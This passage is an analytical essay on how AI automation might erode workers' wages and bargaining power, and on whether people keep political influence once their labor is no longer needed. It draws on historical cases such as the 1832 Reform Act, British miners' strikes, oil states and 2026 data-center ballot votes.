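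In Restrepo's model, better algorithms don't necessarily lower wages. If every task takes half as much compute, each unit of compute produces twice as much, so a worker who saves half as many units is worth the same as before. But if only accounting takes half as much compute, accountants' pay falls by about half. Workers would therefore risk a pay cut in an occupation where AI was improving unusually fast.

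Restrepo's figures also give a rough idea of how long labor's share might last. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. At the lower figure, four billion workers' brains can perform 4 × 10²⁵ operations a second, 40,000 times what all computers can do. Computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007. At that rate, computers would match the workforce in about 40 years, and labor's share could still be as high as half at that point. However, AI may need far less compute to do a job than a worker's brain uses, and then the share would fall much sooner.

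### How soon it could happen

On November 10, 2026, two groups published very different views of the pace of change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI will probably overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow it down. They mean that a company forced to choose would rather have the AI than a team of the world's best researchers. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

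Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation organization METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI itself. From this the forecasters calculate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4 percent, even in the most aggressive version of their model. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at only about 65 percent of the pace they had once predicted. The new forecast is based on real evidence, but it depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR says the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace.

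Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced.

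These views are partly about different things. AI could surpass the best researchers in 2027 while hospitals and insurers were still using it clumsily in 2035. The forecasters predict what AI will be able to do, which is only one factor in when an employer can do without its staff.

Slow adoption would help workers because people could retire instead of losing their jobs, new work would have more time to appear, and fewer people would be looking for other jobs at once. The protections that general AI threatens would disappear one after another, over decades.

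But slow adoption would protect workers' jobs better than their bargaining power. American office workers' outside options seem to have worsened before many of them lost their jobs, and a credible threat to automate can also lower pay. An insurer that would need five years to reorganize around AI can't credibly threaten to replace its claims staff this year. But it wouldn't need to reorganize to withstand a strike if it could rent an AI system that processed most claims until the strike ended.

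## Whether political influence depends on being needed for work

A government that could get its money, soldiers and officials from AI might be able to wait out a protest, much as an insurer with a rented AI system could wait out a strike. Some writers therefore expect people who lose economic leverage to lose political influence too. Others reply that people can vote without having a job.

### Two versions of the argument

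Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people keep governments and markets working in their interest deliberately, by voting, striking and boycotting companies, and also without trying, because governments and markets can't run without them. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Officials can refuse an order, and if a government treats its people badly enough, soldiers from the same towns and families may stop protecting it. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than voting, though people rarely notice it because it has always been there.

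If AI could do all of this work, the dependence would end, even if nobody planned it. Companies would replace people because their competitors did, and governments would do the same to keep up with rival countries. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them. People might live comfortably but have little say over what happened. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land and energy.

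In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) focus on what governments and companies gain from ordinary people. They argue that powerful organizations look after people because people bring in money and can remove leaders by voting or revolting.

Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a child's schooling, and the child later pays $250,000 more in taxes as a result, a net gain of $100,000 for the government. If AI does most of the work and schooling raises the child's future taxes by only $20,000, the government loses $130,000. It may still fund the schooling, but it needs some other reason. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" of countries that rely on oil or mineral revenue and neglect their people.

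In Drago and Laine's account, powerful people mostly stay in charge and stop investing in everyone else, whereas Kulveit and colleagues argue that even the powerful may lose control as they hand over more decisions to AI. The two accounts also differ on remedies. Drago and Laine want to spread AI tools widely so that ordinary people stay productive, and to strengthen democratic institutions. Kulveit and colleagues warn that paying everyone an income from taxes on AI could backfire, because citizens who used to fund the government would depend on it, which would give it economic leverage over them.

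Both accounts rely on roughly the same steps:

1. AI can do most of the work that people do.
2. Workers lose their leverage over employers.
3. Governments can raise money, keep order and run their offices without most people.
4. Governments then have less reason to respond to people.
5. Votes, courts and property don't make up for the loss.

The history of deskilling is evidence about workers and employers. The claims about governments need evidence from politics.

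### The vote as a response to unrest

Britain gave more men the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes then rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to about 19 percent in 1927, and the government did much more for the poor. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the ruling elite feared a revolution and couldn't prevent one with promises, so it shared power with people who were likely to tax it.

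Suppose a revolt would be worth £30 to a poor family over the next ten years, and the elite can afford to pay the family at most £10 a year. A revolt is possible this year, but only in about one year in ten after that. The elite will pay £10 now, and later only in years when a revolt is possible, so the family can expect about £19 in total and prefers to revolt. If the family had the vote, it could tax the elite £10 every year and collect £100 over the ten years.

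If a revolt were possible every other year, the family could expect about £55 from payments alone, and the elite could keep the vote to itself. A stronger threat of revolt can therefore make democracy less likely. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced social insurance but became a democracy only in 1919.

Charles Grey, the prime minister behind the 1832 reform, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Some statistical evidence also suggests that the threat of unrest helped bring about reform. In the winter before the 1831 election, farm laborers in southern England smashed threshing machines and burned barns in the Swing riots. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of 244 English constituencies and found that nearby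 riots made a constituency more likely to elect a supporter of reform. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites research by Aidt and Jensen that found that, between 1820 and 1938, the right to vote spread across Europe when the threat of revolution was high.

But fear wasn't the only reason. In March 1831 the reform bill passed a crucial vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck analyzed how individual members voted. Petitions and peaceful meetings seemed to have mattered more than violent unrest. Some members also supported the bill because their areas would gain seats.

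None of this leverage came from withholding labor. People can riot or sign a petition without a job, and hardship can make them more likely to do so. Acemoglu and Robinson partly attribute the pressure for the 1867 reform to a sharp economic downturn. Mass unemployment caused by AI could therefore increase people's political influence at first. Governments would stop fearing revolt only if they could suppress it without relying on people. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to make this possible, but their prediction is about policing and war, and it could prove right or wrong regardless of what happens to office jobs.

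Acemoglu and Robinson's model also assumes that the elite can't take the vote back. That is a reasonable simplification for explaining why the vote spread, but it leaves out the worry that AI could lead to people losing political influence they already have. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848 and took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850.

### Wages and votes in Britain

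New machinery can hurt workers more when they have few political rights. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) argue in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that workers benefit from new machinery only if demand for their labor also rises and they have enough power to claim a share of the gains. Early industrial workers in Britain often had neither. Fewer than 10 percent of men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. In August 1819, after years of falling pay for handloom weavers, perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform. Troops broke up the meeting by force, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

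Acemoglu and Johnson think the gains from industry reached workers more widely after about 1850. New jobs on the railways and in other industries probably explain this better than the vote does. The vote can't have started it, because the 1832 reform mostly helped the middle class, and working men became a majority of voters in the towns only after 1867. Parliament had also legalized unions in the 1820s, though it still restricted what they could do.

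Employers needed more workers, then pay rose, and then most working men got the vote, which fits the pessimists' view fairly well. But the weavers' protests are a problem for that view, because some of the loudest demands for reform came from people whose work was losing its value.

### Coal miners and oil

*Carbon Democracy* (2011), by the political theorist Timothy Mitchell, makes the most direct case that workers won political rights by withholding labor. Mitchell argues that industrial countries came to depend on coal that passed through a few mines, railways and docks. The miners worked underground, where managers could hardly supervise them, and together with railwaymen and dockers they could cut off a country's energy. Mitchell thinks this power helped workers win the vote, the right to form unions, and social insurance. Oil needed fewer workers, who were easier to supervise, and companies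 could send it through pipelines or redirect a tanker to another port. Mitchell argues that the switch to oil weakened workers, and that governments encouraged it partly for that reason.

British miners' strikes support part of this. In 1912 about a million miners stopped work, and Parliament passed a minimum wage law for them within weeks. In 1972 a miners' strike caused power cuts, and the government gave way. By the 1984 strike, the government had stockpiled coal, and power stations could burn much more oil. Some miners also kept working. There were no power cuts, and the union gave up after nearly a year. As in the two strikes by New York's printers, the employer, here the state, had a better fallback by the later strike.

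Coal explains the vote itself less well. Britain had given many miners the vote by 1884, before they had a national union. Western European governments also expanded pensions and health care in the 1950s and 1960s, as oil was replacing coal. And oil workers sometimes had a lot of power. Their strike in Iran in late 1978 helped bring down the shah.

An AI economy would also depend on a few places that are easy to disrupt, such as chip factories, power stations and data centers. As long as people run these places, those workers could have the kind of leverage the miners had. But a million miners and their families were a large part of British society. The technicians in a country's data centers might number only in the thousands, and a government or a company could buy them off without giving anything to anyone else.

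### Governments that live on oil

Drago and Laine compare the future with countries whose governments get much of their money from natural resources. By their figures, oil supplies about 75 percent of the Saudi government's revenue. In rich countries, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine expect that share to rise toward oil's share in Saudi Arabia as AI companies replace workers as the main source of taxes.

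The comparison is less clear than the name "resource curse" suggests. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI, lists Oman among the countries where oil wealth has left most citizens in abject poverty, but Oman's child mortality figures make that hard to believe.

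Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, faced a communist-backed rebellion in the early 1970s. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who shares money out of fear can stop when the fear passes, and that AI could make revolts much easier to detect and defeat. The elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model also has reason to break its promises once the threat of revolt passes.

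Statistical studies disagree as well. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries exporting a lot of oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil or minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that oil began to hold back democracy in the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies and could keep most of the money. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on who collects the income, and the same could be true of AI.

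Norway is the best-known exception. It gets about 30 percent of its government revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a national fund. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Research that Drago and Laine cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those already quite democratic did not, which is encouraging for today's democracies.

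However, Norway still needs its people. Most Norwegian adults work, and they pay most of the country's taxes. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can handle an oil windfall, but not how one would treat citizens whose work had lost its value.

Kuwait is closer to having a government that doesn't need its citizens' work or taxes. Its citizens pay no income tax, most of those who work have government jobs, and foreigners do most of the other work. The government has given citizens generous benefits for decades. Kuwait also had an elected parliament for most of that time, but the emir suspended it in 2024, and the government has since taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people. This shows that people can be well off under a government that doesn't need their taxes and still have little protection when its policies change. It isn't a case of a democracy failing, because Kuwaitis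 never fully controlled their government.

### People with votes but no jobs

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can have political influence without working. In the 2020 presidential election, about three-quarters of Americans aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24. Since 2011, British governments have usually raised the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, average wage growth and 2.5 percent, a guarantee that few workers have.

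Pensioners also depend on the government for much of their income, and Kulveit and colleagues expect such dependence to weaken people. But the political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in 2003 that Social Security, the American state pension, made older people more active in politics by giving them time, money and a benefit worth defending.

But pensioners are an unusually favorable case. They are a minority, they paid into the system while they worked, and most younger voters expect to retire one day. Poor parents without jobs have had much less success. In 1996 Congress ended the federal guarantee of cash aid to poor American families with children, although these parents had the same right to vote as pensioners. So votes can protect people who don't work, but some much better than others.

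Political rights can also strengthen themselves. Aidt and Leon-Ablan report in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?* that areas that gained representation in the 1832 reform then sent more petitions to Parliament, partly because local groups had become better organized. Citizens who are used to being heard may be harder to ignore than people who never had a vote.

Ownership can also provide income and influence without a job. Britain's landowners dominated politics for centuries without doing much work. If people owned shares in AI companies, they could live on the profits, but the poorer half of American households currently own only about 1 percent of the country's stocks. Owning the wrong kind of asset may also not preserve influence for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial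 Revolution despite their strong starting position.

A public fund could spread ownership more widely, but it would still depend on politics. Since 1982, Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half because the state was short of money, and legislators have since mostly ignored the legal formula for setting it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes giving people economic leverage like workers' power to withhold labor. For example, citizens might each control a small share of the country's computing capacity and be able to refuse to rent it out. This would work only as long as the government couldn't take the computers.

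In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the theory of gradual disempowerment treats people as onlookers. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss of influence leads to another, but say little about people organizing to stop it. Jedlička points to the Luddites and the Hollywood writers, and suggests that the skilled professionals AI threatens may be better placed to organize than earlier workers. He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does.

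The objection is good, especially for the years before AI can do most work, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The Luddites also organized, and their direct impact was short-lived.

### Data centers on the ballot

On November 3, 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of the 41 votes, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) attributes the results to anger over utility bills and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organizers had campaigned on these issues for years.

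These voters had leverage that didn't come from their jobs, since a retired teacher's vote counted as much as a programmer's. AI companies need land, water and electricity, and American towns can often decide who gets to build there.

A town that rejects a data center is a bit like a single worker who quits, because the company can try the next town. The dockworkers won by closing every port on the coast, and voters would similarly need restrictions across a whole state or country. That may be starting to happen. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that data centers were prominent in the platforms of Democratic candidates in Texas. The state's new senator wants to end a tax exemption for data centers that researchers project will cost about $3.3 billion, and its new governor had called for a temporary ban on building them. Companies could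 still build abroad, though moving is expensive and voters there could also object.

The votes are strong evidence that people can still use elections against a rich industry. They are weaker evidence that people could do so after losing their economic importance, because most working-age Americans still have jobs, pay taxes and buy things, and no government could yet manage without them.

Voters could use their influence now to keep themselves needed. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, distinguishes compensating people for lost work from limiting or shaping how employers use AI. Compensation helps people who lose their jobs, but they depend on future governments to keep paying. Limits on employers' use of AI could preserve some of workers' leverage, but would sacrifice some of the wealth that AI would create.

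### Who carries out a vote

Drago and Laine could reply that people won these rights because they could withhold something, and keep them for the same reason. An election removes a president only if officials count the votes and soldiers accept the result. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and crowds got in their way. Within hours, enough legislators reached the chamber to vote against martial law. If the president had commanded machines that obeyed every order, the vote might never have taken place.

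*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that even dictators need other people to carry out their orders. An AI army and civil service loyal to one person would remove that limit on their power. It would also make a coup more likely in a democracy, since a few insiders could plan one without persuading thousands of soldiers.

This is a serious risk, but it has little to do with how many people have jobs. The South Korean soldiers had influence because they were armed. A country could automate nearly all its office work and still have human soldiers and judges who could refuse an unlawful order. If it automated its army instead, citizens might lose their political rights while most of them still had jobs and the economy still depended on them. Laws about who may control military AI could therefore protect democracy even if nothing could protect office workers' wages.

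The reply also exaggerates how much rights depend on leverage. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and competition between parties contributed to democracy, especially to votes for women. Rich countries spend heavily on people with severe disabilities, who can't threaten to withhold much. People act on moral beliefs, and officials often follow the law without calculating what they would gain by breaking it. But habits and beliefs that formed while everyone was needed might not last for generations after people were no longer needed.

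### What the loss of a trade has cost in politics

The history of deskilling supports the claim that machines can take away workers' leverage over employers, but it gives little direct evidence that those workers then lose their political rights. Britain's handloom weavers lost most of their income before 1832, yet over the following century the country extended the vote to nearly all adults. The New York printers lost control of typesetting but kept their votes. However, both governments still needed most other people, so these cases can't show what would happen if a government needed hardly anyone.

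Workers can lose political influence without losing any rights if they lose their union, because unions persuade their members to vote and help pay for campaigns. In 2018, James Feigenbaum, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Vanessa Williamson compared neighboring American counties on either side of state borders and estimated that right-to-work laws, which weaken unions' finances, lowered turnout by 2 to 3 percentage points and the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 3.5 points.

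A machine can also weaken a union by eliminating its members' jobs, as typesetting computers did to the printers' union. AI could therefore weaken workers' political influence long before any government could do without their work. For instance, it could shrink the unions of teachers and civil servants, which are among the largest remaining in the United States.
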